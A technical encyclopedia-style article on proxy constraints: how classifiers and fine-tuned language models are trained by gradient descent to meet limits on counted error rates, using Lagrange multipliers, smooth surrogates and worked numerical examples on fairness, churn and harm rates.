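# Proxy constraints: training classifiers by gradient descent to meet limits on error counts and rates

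## Limits on error rates and how they enter training

In machine learning, a proxy constraint is a smooth function that stands in for a limit on counted errors while an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters. The limit might be "at most 1% false positives" or "catch at least 95% of the real cases". It is easy to check a finished model against such a limit by running it on examples and counting the errors, but harder to train a model to meet it. The standard training method, gradient descent, lowers a quantity by following its slope with respect to the parameters, and a count has no useful slope. The proxy constraint provides a slope to follow, while the true count still determines how much weight training gives to the limit.

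People want such limits because average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even when some are worse than others. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) gives the example of a test that classifies tumours from gene activity. Missing a malignant tumour is far worse than flagging a benign one, so a hospital might cap the share of healthy patients it sends for needless treatment and look for the test that misses the fewest cancers under that cap. In the paper's other example, a system that monitors a computer network for intrusions should flag about as many events as the staff have time to inspect.

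### From scores to counts

A binary classifier sorts examples into a positive and a negative class, usually in two steps. First, a function f(x;θ) turns the features x of an example into a single number, the score. The model's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. Then a threshold turns the score into a decision. The threshold here is always 0, so a score of 0 or more means a positive decision and a lower score means a negative one. If a classifier uses another threshold t, subtracting t from every score moves the threshold to 0 without changing any decisions.

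Comparing the decisions with the true labels gives four counts. True positives (TP) are positive examples that the classifier labels positive, and false negatives (FN) are the positive examples it misses. True negatives (TN) are negative examples that it labels negative, and false positives (FP) are the negative examples it wrongly flags. Three rates follow from these:

- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative examples that the classifier flags.
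- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive examples that it finds.
- Coverage is the share of all examples, whatever their label, that it labels positive.

Suppose a dataset contains ten negative examples, and the current model gives them the scores −3.0, −2.5, −2.0, −1.5, −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.5. The model classifies the two examples with scores above 0 as positive, so its false positive rate is 20%. This meets a limit of 25%, but with only ten examples the rate changes in steps of ten percentage points. If training moves the score of −0.2 to just above 0, the rate rises to 30% and exceeds the limit.

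### Rate constraints

False positive rate, recall and coverage are all the same calculation on different sets of examples: take a set, and find the share of it that the classifier labels positive or negative. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, build a general definition on this. Let I[·] be an indicator, a function that is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a dataset D containing |D| examples, the positive and negative classification rates are

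p⁺(D) = (1/|D|) Σ I[f(x;θ) ≥ 0]

p⁻(D) = (1/|D|) Σ I[f(x;θ) < 0]

where both sums run over the examples x in D. A rate constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of such rates over datasets D₁, D₂ and so on:

Σₖ ( αₖ p⁺(Dₖ) + βₖ p⁻(Dₖ) ) ≤ κ

The practitioner chooses the weights αₖ and βₖ, the datasets Dₖ and the limit κ. The choice of datasets accounts for most of the range of constraints the formula can express. In the table, D is the full set of examples, P is the subset with positive true labels, and N is the subset with negative true labels. The percentages are only illustrative.

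| Requirement | As a rate constraint |
|---|---|
| False positive rate at most 25% | p⁺(N) ≤ 0.25 |
| Recall at least 95% | p⁻(P) ≤ 0.05 |
| Coverage at most 10% | p⁺(D) ≤ 0.10 |
| Churn at most 5%: the new model may reverse the old model's decision on one example in twenty | a·p⁺(D₀) + b·p⁻(D₁) ≤ 0.05, where the old model labels D₀ negative and D₁ positive, and a and b are the shares of D that fall in D₀ and D₁ |
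| Equal opportunity: recall in groups A and B within 2 points of each other | p⁺(P in A) − p⁺(P in B) ≤ 0.02, and the same with A and B exchanged |

The recall row needs restating because its requirement is a lower limit, and the general formula only has an upper one. Every example gets one decision or the other, so p⁺ and p⁻ always add up to 1, and finding at least 95% of the positives is the same as missing at most 5% of them. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) point out in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* that the identity p⁺ + p⁻ = 1 turns any weighted sum of rates into one with no negative weights, plus a constant. The equal opportunity row, for instance, becomes p⁺(P in A) + p⁻(P in B) ≤ 1.02.

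Churn, probably the least familiar entry, covers every decision that changes when a new model replaces an old one, whether the change is good or bad. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for changed predictions that bring no net improvement. Part of the reason to limit churn is that it makes a new model harder to test. Goh and colleagues imagine a deployed model that is 70% accurate and a candidate that is 75% accurate. If the two disagree on only 5% of examples, and the candidate is right every time, about a dozen fresh labels are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the candidate is better. If they instead disagree on 55% of examples, with only the candidate right on 30% and only the deployed model right on 25%, the accuracies are the same but the comparison takes close to a thousand labels.

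*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduces equal opportunity, defined as equal true positive rates, or recall, across groups. In lending, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to; the definition places no condition on those who would default. The table allows a gap of two percentage points because exact equality is hard to reach when rates are computed from counts. If one group has seven positive examples and the other has ten, the two rates can be equal only at 0% and 100%. Cotter and colleagues also advise leaving some margin between the upper and lower bounds when a requirement is an equality, to make the optimisation easier.

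Constraints can apply to datasets other than the training set, including unlabelled ones. Coverage and churn depend only on the model's decisions, so a practitioner can impose them on a large pool of unlabelled examples, which are cheap to collect. One model can also be subject to many constraints at once. Goh and colleagues describe a classifier that must reach 90% recall on each of 50 small datasets from 50 countries, make mostly the same decisions as an earlier model on an unlabelled set, and correctly classify 100 examples where mistakes would be especially embarrassing. Some familiar measures are less straightforward to constrain, including precision (the share of positive decisions that are correct), because its denominator changes with the model.

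### The constrained problem and its multipliers

Ordinary training minimises a loss g₀(θ), a number that measures how badly the scores fit the training labels on average. Limits turn this into a constrained problem. Move everything in each limit to one side, so that the limit reads "at most zero", and the problem becomes

minimise g₀(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

where m is the number of constraints. A model that satisfies all of them is feasible. In the ten-score example there is one constraint, g(θ) = p⁺(N) − 0.25, and its current value is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the model is feasible. This g, which comes from the true counts, is the original constraint. The adjective separates it from any smooth function that training may put in its place.

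Gradient descent minimises a single function and has no built-in place for side conditions. The usual remedy is to fold them into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(θ,λ) = g₀(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ)

Each λᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative weight on one constraint. The task is now to find the θ that makes L smallest when, for each θ, the multipliers take whatever values make L largest. This is equivalent to the constrained problem. If θ breaks a limit, the corresponding gᵢ is positive, so raising λᵢ increases L without bound, and that θ cannot be the minimum. If θ meets every limit, each term λᵢgᵢ is zero or negative, so the largest possible L is the loss g₀(θ). Minimizing over θ therefore gives the smallest loss among the feasible models. *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) notes that the equivalence does not require the functions to be convex (bowl-shaped,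 with no separate valleys), so it also holds for neural networks, whose functions are not convex.

In practice an algorithm approaches such a point by small steps. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a simple scheme, alternating gradient descent-ascent, which first updates the multiplier and then the parameters:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ g(θ))

θ ← θ − η_θ × (slope of L with respect to θ, at the new λ)

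Here η_λ and η_θ are step sizes, positive numbers chosen in advance. The first line keeps raising the multiplier as long as the model violates its constraint, and lowers it, stopping at zero, while the model is below the limit. In the ten-score example, let λ be 0.5 and η_λ be 2. At a false positive rate of 20%, g is −0.05 and λ drops to 0.4, so the next parameter step gives slightly more relative weight to the ordinary loss. At 30%, g would be +0.05 and λ would rise to 0.6, giving more weight to removing false positives.

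Researchers often describe this as a game between two players. The model player chooses θ to make L small, and the multiplier player chooses λ to make it large. Each player is only a name for one of the two updates, but the description is useful because the updates require different information about the constraint. As Gallego-Posada and colleagues observe, the multiplier update requires only the value of g, because the slope of L with respect to λ is g(θ). Counting gives that value exactly. The parameter update requires the slope of g with respect to θ, for which counting gives no useful value.

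A fixed penalty is a constraint function added to the loss with a weight chosen before training. It is the special case of the scheme above in which η_λ is zero, so the multiplier stays at its starting value.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest precursor is the Neyman–Pearson approach to hypothesis testing, which sets an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm and minimizes the probability of a miss under that limit. The classical theory assumes that the statistician knows the probability distributions under both hypotheses, or at least a good deal about their form. Scott and Nowak developed a version for learning, where only a sample of examples from each class is available. They built on work by Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel, which they believed to be the first theoretical study of the problem. In the terms used here, the problem has a single rate constraint, p⁺(N) ≤ κ.

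Scott and Nowak also explained why one might prefer a limit to the more common practice of giving each kind of error a cost. Nobody can say with much confidence how many times worse it is to miss a malignant tumour than to flag a benign one. Cost-based methods also rely on estimates of how common each class is, but the training data probably come from a cancer research institution, whose patients are not a representative sample of the population. Setting a cap on the false positive rate requires neither the relative costs nor the class frequencies. Somebody still has to choose the cap, and Scott and Nowak concede that in some applications a cost may be easier to set.

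In 2016, Goh and colleagues extended the approach from one error rate to weighted sums of rates on several datasets, which they called "dataset constraints". Their training algorithm handled only linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, and was slow with more than a handful of constraints. In 2018, Cotter and colleagues, an overlapping group, renamed dataset constraints "rate constraints" and switched to stochastic gradient methods, which estimate slopes from small batches of data and can train neural networks. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues published the journal version in 2019.

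The term "proxy constraints" dates from the same period. Earlier methods had dealt with the missing slope by replacing the indicator or rate with a surrogate, a differentiable function, in both players' updates. The multiplier then responded to the surrogate's value instead of the actual rate, so training aimed at a different limit from the one specified. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses the surrogate only in the model player's update, because the other player doesn't need a slope. The paper reserves the word "proxy" for a surrogate that just one of the two players uses.

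*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Cebere and colleagues, 2025) extends rate constraints from two classes to many and trains under them with differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. The method uses smoothed rates for both updates, so in the 2018 terminology it has surrogates but no proxies. TFCO, the TensorFlow library that grew out of the Google work, no longer has active maintainers. Cooper, a PyTorch library that borrows heavily from TFCO's design, includes the 2018 method.

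## Why a counted rate gives gradient descent nothing to follow

The slope of a counted rate is almost always zero, and the chain rule shows why. The false positive rate p⁺(N) averages the indicator I[f(x;θ) ≥ 0] over the negative examples, so its slope with respect to θ is

slope of p⁺(N) = (1/|N|) Σ I′(f(x;θ)) × ∂f(x;θ)/∂θ

Neural network software routinely computes the last factor, which is how fast a score changes with the parameters. The problem is I′, the slope of the indicator. The indicator is flat on both sides of the threshold, so I′ is 0 there. At the threshold, where the score is exactly 0, the indicator jumps and I′ does not exist.

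The simplest possible parameter is a constant b added to every score. Raising or lowering b by 0.1 moves the scores of all ten negative examples, but the same two stay above the threshold, so the rate stays at 20%. Lowering b by 0.5 takes the score of 0.4 to −0.1, and the rate drops at once to 10%.

| Shift b | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| from −1.5 to just under −0.4 | 10% |
| from −0.4 to just under 0.2 | 20% |
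| from 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 30% |
| from 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 40% |

The slope is zero within each row. Real models have many parameters, which move different scores by different amounts, but the rate is still piecewise constant, meaning that it stays the same within regions of parameter space and jumps at their edges.

Of the two defects, the zero slope is the one that hinders training. Neural networks contain many functions that lack a derivative at a single point, but they can still be trained because the slopes on either side are informative. An indicator behaves worse at its threshold than those functions do. Cotter and colleagues call it "not even semi-differentiable" because the slope from one side is infinite. This rarely matters, though, because a score almost never lands on exactly 0.

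Ordinary training would have the same problem if it minimised the number of mistakes, so it uses the loss g₀ instead. The substitution matters less there because the loss doesn't have to reach a particular value, whereas a constrained rate has to meet a specific numerical limit.

### Training on the count anyway

Suppose the limit on false positives is 15% and the rate is 20%, so that g = 0.05. With the slope of g equal to zero, the parameter update from the previous section becomes

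θ ← θ − η_θ × (slope of g₀ + λ × 0)

This is the same update as in training without a constraint. The multiplier update still works as designed. With a step size of 2, it adds 0.1 to λ at every step, so λ rises from 0.5 to 100.5 after a thousand steps and keeps climbing as long as the violation lasts. The larger λ has no effect on the model because it multiplies a gradient of zero.

The rate may still fall below 15% by luck, because lowering the loss tends to push down the scores of negative examples. λ then decreases again without having had any effect. If a method instead forces the weights on the loss and the constraints to sum to one, the constraint's share grows towards one, the loss's share shrinks towards zero, and plain gradient steps shrink with it. Cotter and colleagues point out that adding a fixed penalty for violations to the loss also fails with a first-order method, because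 the same derivative is missing.

When the constraint does have a slope, the multiplier can fall as well as rise. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains a language model with a cap on the average of a learned measure of harm. The multiplier rises while the model exceeds the cap and falls once the model is below it, all within 20 training steps. A multiplier that only rises may therefore mean that the constraint has no slope, but this also happens when no model can meet the limit. Checking whether the constraint's gradient is zero tells the two cases apart.

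### The slope that a sample hides

The slope is zero because the rate is counted over a finite set of examples. The rate over the population those examples come from can have a nonzero slope.

Imagine the scores of all possible negative examples as a continuous distribution with density h(s), meaning that a narrow interval of width w around s contains a share of about h(s) × w of them. Shifting every score by b makes positive all the examples whose original score was at least −b. The false positive rate is then the area under h to the right of −b, and a small increase in b adds a thin strip at the left edge of that area. The height of the strip is h(−b), so

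slope of the population rate with respect to b = h(−b)

At b = 0 this is h(0), the density of the negative examples' scores at the threshold. For a general parameter, the slope is h(0) multiplied by the average rate at which the scores at the threshold change with that parameter. Examples far from the threshold contribute nothing, since a tiny change cannot flip their decisions.

Suppose the ten scores came from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.3, close to the mean and spread of the scores themselves. The population's false positive rate would be 22.1%, and the density at the threshold would be about 0.23. Adding 0.1 to every score would raise the population's rate by about 2.3 percentage points, to 24.4%, but would leave the rate counted on the ten examples unchanged.

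More data does not solve this problem. With a million negative examples, the rate changes in steps of 0.0001 percentage points, so its graph looks smooth, but each step is still flat and has a derivative of zero. A larger sample brings the rate closer to the population's rate without bringing its derivative any closer to the population's slope.

What does help is to look at a wider stretch than a single point. Count the scores within a distance w of the threshold, then divide by the number of examples and by the width of the window, 2w. The result estimates h(0):

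| Distance w from the threshold | Scores inside the window | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 4 of 10 | 0.2 |

A narrow window contains few examples, so the estimate is erratic, while a wide one gives a steadier estimate but includes examples far from the threshold. Replacing the indicator's jump with a gradual rise implicitly applies such a window, because every example on the rise contributes to the slope. A surrogate therefore estimates the slope of the population rate, with an error that depends on how widely it smooths. This assumes that the scores have a density. If the population consists of a few kinds of identical example, its rate also moves in steps.

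### When the outputs are random

No surrogate is necessary when a model draws its outputs at random. A language model usually does this, sampling its answer from a probability distribution that its parameters determine, whereas a classifier with a threshold always makes the same decision on the same example. A small change in the language model's parameters may leave any particular answer as harmful as it was, but it makes some answers slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, so the expected share of harmful answers changes smoothly.

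Let π_θ(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and let c(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

expected rate = Σ π_θ(y) c(y)

with the sum running over all possible answers. The parameters appear only in π_θ, so nobody has to differentiate c. The sum has far too many terms to compute, but the slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π, which allows a rearrangement:

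slope of the expected rate = Σ π_θ(y) × c(y) × (slope of log π_θ(y))

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers. To estimate it, draw some answers, label each one 0 or 1, multiply the label by the slope of the answer's log-probability, and take the mean. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. (In statistics "score" is a name for the slope of a log-probability, and has nothing to do with a classifier's score.)

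We can check the estimate on a model with only two possible answers. Suppose the harmful answer has probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and q is currently 0.2. Differentiating q directly gives a slope of q(1 − q) = 0.16. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − q = 0.8 for the harmful answer and −q = −0.2 for the harmless one. The harmful answer counts as 1 and the harmless one as 0, so one draw gives an estimate of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 with probability 0.2, and 0 × (−0.2) = 0 with probability 0.8. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which matches the slope found directly.

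However, no single draw gives 0.16. The standard deviation of one estimate is 0.32, twice the true slope, and reducing the typical error to a tenth of the slope takes 400 draws. In this example, the number of draws needed is 100 × (1 − q)/q, so it grows as the behaviour gets rarer, reaching 9,900 at q = 0.01. Limits on harmful behaviour usually concern rare events, which need the most draws.

A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average label, from each label before multiplying. This leaves the expected estimate unchanged, because the slope of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's answers. With q as the baseline, the number of draws needed falls from 400 to 225 at a rate of 20%, but only from 9,900 to about 9,700 at a rate of 1%.

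The smoothness also depends on the randomness. If a developer trains a model with random sampling and then deploys it to always give the most likely answer, the deployed model has a different rate from the one that training controlled, and that rate changes in jumps. Likewise, a classifier that chose each label at random according to its predicted probabilities would have a smooth expected rate, but most classifiers in use apply a threshold, so their rates also change in jumps.

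### Limits on harmful answers

Fine-tuning language models for safety is a natural use for such constraints, but the best-known method limits something other than the share of harmful answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a learned model of human preferences. It uses two such preference models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model is trained on people's rankings and safety labels to give each answer a number that should be above 0 for harmful answers and below 0 for harmless ones.

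The goal they wrote down first was a cost of at most 0 for every possible answer. Since reinforcement learning can hardly guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost:

average of C(y,x) + d ≤ 0

where C(y,x) is the cost of answer y to prompt x. The constant d is there to influence the probability of harmful answers. The average cost had to be at most 0 in the first of three training rounds and at most −3 in the other two.

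The average cost does not determine the share of harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies the stricter limit even though 10% of the answers are harmful. If all ten have a cost of −2, the model fails that limit even though none of its answers is harmful. Training can also lower the average by making harmless answers look even more harmless, which leaves the share of harmful answers unchanged.

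The method still worked well in practice. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after the third round. Some of that drop may be due to the new adversarial prompts that Dai and colleagues added between rounds. They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier. But nobody had specified the 2.45% rate in advance. A developer who wanted at most 1% would have had to guess a value of d, train the model, count the harmful answers, and try another value if the rate was wrong.

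Because the model samples its answers, Dai and colleagues could have used 0/1 labels in the same algorithm despite the missing gradient. But a graded cost distinguishes between answers even when all of them are harmless, or all harmful, so each batch carries more information. The kind of grading also seems to matter. In one of their comparisons, training on the raw output of a safety classifier reduced harm much less than training on the cost model, which had also learned from rankings. A proxy constraint would use the graded cost to update the parameters and the counted share of harmful answers to set the multiplier.

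Several successors still limit average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the model meets its limit, but the limit is still on expected cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues object that an average hides rare, severe failures, and they compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would exceed any given cost no more often than the reference does. The constraint they train on is weaker because it adds up the improvements across the distribution and ignores any part that gets worse. Even the ideal version would limit harm relative to the reference model rather than cap it at a fixed percentage.

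*Safety as a Budget* (2026) constrains something closer to a share. It sets one limit on harmful help in response to harmful requests and another on refusals of benign ones. Both limits apply to the average probability that an automated scorer assigns, "rather than a thresholded indicator". This average equals the expected share if the scorer is well calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the answers it rates at 0.3 are harmful. But if the scorer gives every harmless answer a 0.1, the average for a set of entirely harmless answers is 10%, when the true rate is zero.

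Other researchers constrain the share itself. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed costs that are 1 when an unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so the limit is the desired rate of that behaviour. With other costs, a practitioner may first have to train without constraints to find out what range of values is normal. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied these 0/1 costs to the fine-tuning of language models. Their method extends GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each result and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is the baseline described above. It cannot help when a group contains no violations, because such a group provides no slope for the constraint. At a violation rate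 of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no violations.

The division creates a subtler problem. If the algorithm adds up the reward and the weighted costs before dividing by the standard deviation of the total, changing one multiplier also rescales everything else. Girgis and colleagues ran into this when they trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a target of staying on the drivable area 99% of the time. The multiplier for that constraint rose almost to its maximum, yet the model did not reach the target. The constraint had a slope here, but the scaling had weakened the multiplier's effect. Standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them made the model respond within about a thousand steps. On a benchmark of difficult real scenes, compliance was 92.8% with this change and 88.7% without it, both short of 99%. However, the changed update no longer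 follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, also limit a share, but one whose gradient is again zero. They take a fixed set of prompts with safe answers and measure how much less likely each answer becomes during fine-tuning. At most 5% of the examples may deteriorate by more than a set threshold. They prove that a limit on the average deterioration cannot ensure this. For example, if 10% of the examples worsen by 0.5 and the rest do not change, the average is only 0.05, but 10% of the examples exceed a threshold of 0.1.

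The answers are fixed, so the model samples nothing. The share is a count over a finite list, and it is as flat as the false positive rate of the ten examples. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the indicator with a smooth function that has a slope and is never below the indicator, so a model that meets the limit on the smooth function also meets the limit on the count. They tested the method by fine-tuning models on data that was half harmful. On a task of classifying review sentiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's share of harmful answers to new prompts from 35.0% to 54.6%, while constrained fine-tuning ended at 34.0%. A third of the answers were still harmful because the 5% limit applies to deterioration on the stored examples, and the model already gave harmful answers before fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab leave a limit on the model's own generated answers to future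 work.

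## Building a differentiable stand-in for a count

Four surrogates commonly replace the indicator. The hinge is zero up to a score of −1 and then rises in a straight line, and the logistic function is a smooth curve of roughly the same shape. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and a parameter k sets its steepness. The ramp also rises from 0 to 1, but in a straight line with flat stretches on either side. In work on false positive limits, Cotter et al. trace the hinge to Davenport et al. (2010) and the ramp to Gasso et al. (2011).

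The table compares these functions for an example with score s. The last column gives each function's average over the ten negative examples from earlier, on which the actual false positive rate is 0.20.

| Surrogate | Formula | Never below the indicator? | Convex in s? | Examples with a slope | Average on the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + s) | Yes | Yes | Scores above −1, all equally | 0.54 |
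| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^s) | Yes | Yes | All, more for higher scores | 0.69 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−ks)) | No | No | All, mostly near 0 | 0.32 at k = 1 |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, s + ½)) | No | No | Scores between −½ and ½, all equally | 0.22 |
| Shifted ramp | min(1, max(0, s + 1)) | Yes | No | Scores between −1 and 0, all equally | 0.35 |

The logistic function must use the base-2 logarithm to equal 1 at the threshold. With the natural logarithm, it would be only 0.69 there, which is below the indicator.

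For the hinge, the five lowest scores contribute nothing and the others contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.5. Nearly half of the 5.4 total comes from the example with a score of 1.5, which is only one false positive. The sigmoid's average is too high because each of the eight true negatives adds something, from 0.05 for the score of −3.0 to 0.45 for the score of −0.2.

With a limit of 25%, the hinge and the sigmoid both indicate a violation, although the model meets the limit. If training also used the surrogate's value to update the multiplier, the update would be wrong too. In the earlier example, λ fell from 0.5 to 0.4, but with the hinge average in place of the true rate, it would rise to 1.08.

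### What an upper bound guarantees

If a surrogate is never below the indicator, keeping its average within a limit also keeps the error rate within that limit. For example, if the hinge average is at most 0.25, the false positive rate is at most 25%. Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint on fine-tuning has the same kind of guarantee.

The guarantee can make the classifier stricter than necessary. Bringing the hinge average of the ten scores down to 0.25 by shifting them all equally requires lowering each by about 0.73. Only the highest score then remains above the threshold, so the true rate is 10%, when 20% would have been acceptable. The same shift would also lower the scores of the positive examples and reduce recall.

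Any convex upper bound is loose in this way. The slope of a convex function never decreases as s grows, so once the function starts to rise, it keeps rising far beyond the indicator's maximum of 1. A function that levels off at 1, like the shifted ramp, is tighter but not convex. Convexity matters most for linear classifiers, where a convex surrogate makes the constraint convex in θ and an algorithm can reliably find the best solution. A neural network's constraint is not convex in θ with any of these surrogates, so there is less reason to accept the looseness.

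The ordinary sigmoid offers no such guarantee and can underestimate the true rate. If all the negative examples score 0.1, the sigmoid average at k = 1 is about 0.52, while the true false positive rate is 100%. If three of ten negatives score 0.1 and the other seven score −5, the true rate is 30%, which violates the 25% limit, but the sigmoid average is 0.16. Doubling the sigmoid makes it an upper bound, because its value at the threshold is then 1, but the average on the original ten scores becomes 0.64.

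### How sharp to make the step

Raising k makes the sigmoid more like the indicator, so its average approaches the true rate, but it also brings back the indicator's flatness. The next table shows both effects on the ten scores. Its last column gives the slope of the average when all the scores shift together. That slope was 0.23 for the population in the earlier bell-curve example.

| k | Average | Slope at score −0.2 | Slope at score 1.5 | Slope of the average |
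|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.321 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.211 | 1.05 | 0.000003 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.002 | about 10⁻³¹ | 0.0002 |

At k = 50 the average is correct to three decimals, but the slope is practically zero. At k = 10 the slope is still useful near the threshold, but almost zero for the example at 1.5. That may be harmless if the limit is 15%, because the model can meet it by moving the score of 0.4 below zero. A 5% limit requires moving both false positives below zero, and the slope at 1.5 is about 50,000 times smaller with k = 10 than with k = 1.

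Choosing the sigmoid's sharpness involves the same trade-off as choosing between narrow and wide windows in the previous section. The right sharpness depends on how many examples lie near the threshold. The sigmoid can be much steeper with a million examples than with ten.

The surrogate average also depends on the scale of the scores, which can change without changing any decisions. Multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect on the sigmoid as multiplying k by 10. For the hinge, it raises the average from 0.54 to 2.1, and dividing the scores by 10 also raises it, to 0.90, though the true rate stays at 20%. The surrogate average can therefore rise or fall during training even when the number of errors stays the same.

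### When one rate is subtracted from another

The examples so far have limited a single rate. Fairness constraints usually limit the difference between two, and then an upper bound on the indicator is not enough. Take the equal opportunity constraint from the first section, and let A and B stand for the positive examples in the two groups:

p⁺(A) − p⁺(B) ≤ 0.02

Suppose we replace both rates with hinge averages. The first average is at least p⁺(A), as it should be. But the second is at least p⁺(B), so subtracting it can make the difference too small. If all four examples in A score 0.5, and the four in B score −1, −1, −1 and 9, the true difference is 100% − 25%, or 75 percentage points in favour of A. The hinge averages are 1.5 and 2.5, so their difference is −1.0, and the model appears to favour B.

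The rate with the minus sign needs a lower bound. We can get one from the hinge by turning it around. I[s ≥ 0] equals 1 − I[s < 0], and the mirror-image hinge max(0, 1 − s) is never below I[s < 0], so

I[s ≥ 0] ≥ 1 − max(0, 1 − s) = min(1, s)

Using the ordinary hinge for A and this lower bound for B gives

p⁺(A) − p⁺(B) ≤ (average over A of max(0, 1 + s)) + (average over B of max(0, 1 − s)) − 1

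In the example, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.0, which is above the true value of 0.75. Goh and colleagues pointed out this rearrangement as a way to remove negative weights.

The bound is valid but much too loose for this purpose. Since max(0, 1 + s) is at least 1 + s, and max(0, 1 − s) is at least 1 − s, the right-hand side is at least 1 plus the mean score in A minus the mean score in B. For it to be at most 0.02, the mean score in B must be at least 0.98 higher than in A. But equal opportunity also limits the difference in the other direction, and the hinge version of that limit requires the mean score in A to be at least 0.98 higher than in B, so no model can satisfy both limits. The same argument applies to every other convex upper bound, because each of them lies on or above a straight line that has a height of at least 1 at the threshold.

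In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) found this problem in a method by Wu, Zhang and Wu that combines upper and lower bounds of this kind and sets their limits with a more elaborate formula. On a synthetic dataset of 600 points, no solution satisfied both constraints when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in both directions. Since two rates cannot differ by more than 1, the method could give no useful guarantee on this dataset.

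One solution is to choose a bounded surrogate that closely approximates the indicator. Another is to judge compliance by counting, as proxy constraints do. Cotter and colleagues define a proxy as a sufficiently smooth upper bound on the original constraint, so their method also has the sign problem.

### Average scores in place of rates

The simplest surrogate is the score itself. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) measured unfairness by the covariance between people's group membership and their scores, and constrained that covariance to be small. They applied this method to logistic regression and support vector machines, and reported fine-grained control over fairness, often with only a small loss of accuracy. They aimed for a small gap between the groups' positive classification rates. Exact equality of these rates is called demographic parity, which, unlike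 equal opportunity, ignores the true labels.

With two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between their mean scores, so the constraint amounts to replacing each indicator with the score s. Equal means do not imply equal rates. Suppose group A has scores −1, −1, −1 and 3, and group B has scores 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both means are 0, but 25% of A and 75% of B get a positive decision. Adding a constant to every score leaves the difference in means at zero but can change the rates. Adding 2 makes the rates 100% for A and 75% for B, and adding 4 makes both 100%. Lohaus and colleagues proved in general that changing this constant, the intercept, does not affect the covariance constraint.

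They then measured how much it matters on six real datasets. The classifiers score an example by its similarity to stored training examples, using either a linear kernel, which gives a straight decision boundary, or a radial one, which allows a curved one. All the constrained models had a tolerance of zero. The table shows average test results over ten runs, with gaps between 0 and 1. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, represented here by 38 yes/no attributes, and the task is to predict whether the person is smiling. Adult and Dutch are census datasets, and the task is to predict high income. The groups in all three are men and women.

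| Dataset and kernel | Linear measure, before and after the constraint | True gap, before and after the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 |
| Dutch, radial | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| CelebA, linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Adult, radial | 0.52 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.20 |

Training nearly eliminated the linear measure in every row, but it nearly eliminated the true gap only in the first. The difference between the two Dutch rows fits Lohaus and colleagues' explanation that a flexible model can shift the group means by changing a few people's scores a lot, while leaving almost all the decisions unchanged. A simple model has less freedom to do this. That may be why Zafar and colleagues had good results with simpler classifiers, although the CelebA row shows that the true gap can remain even with a straight boundary.

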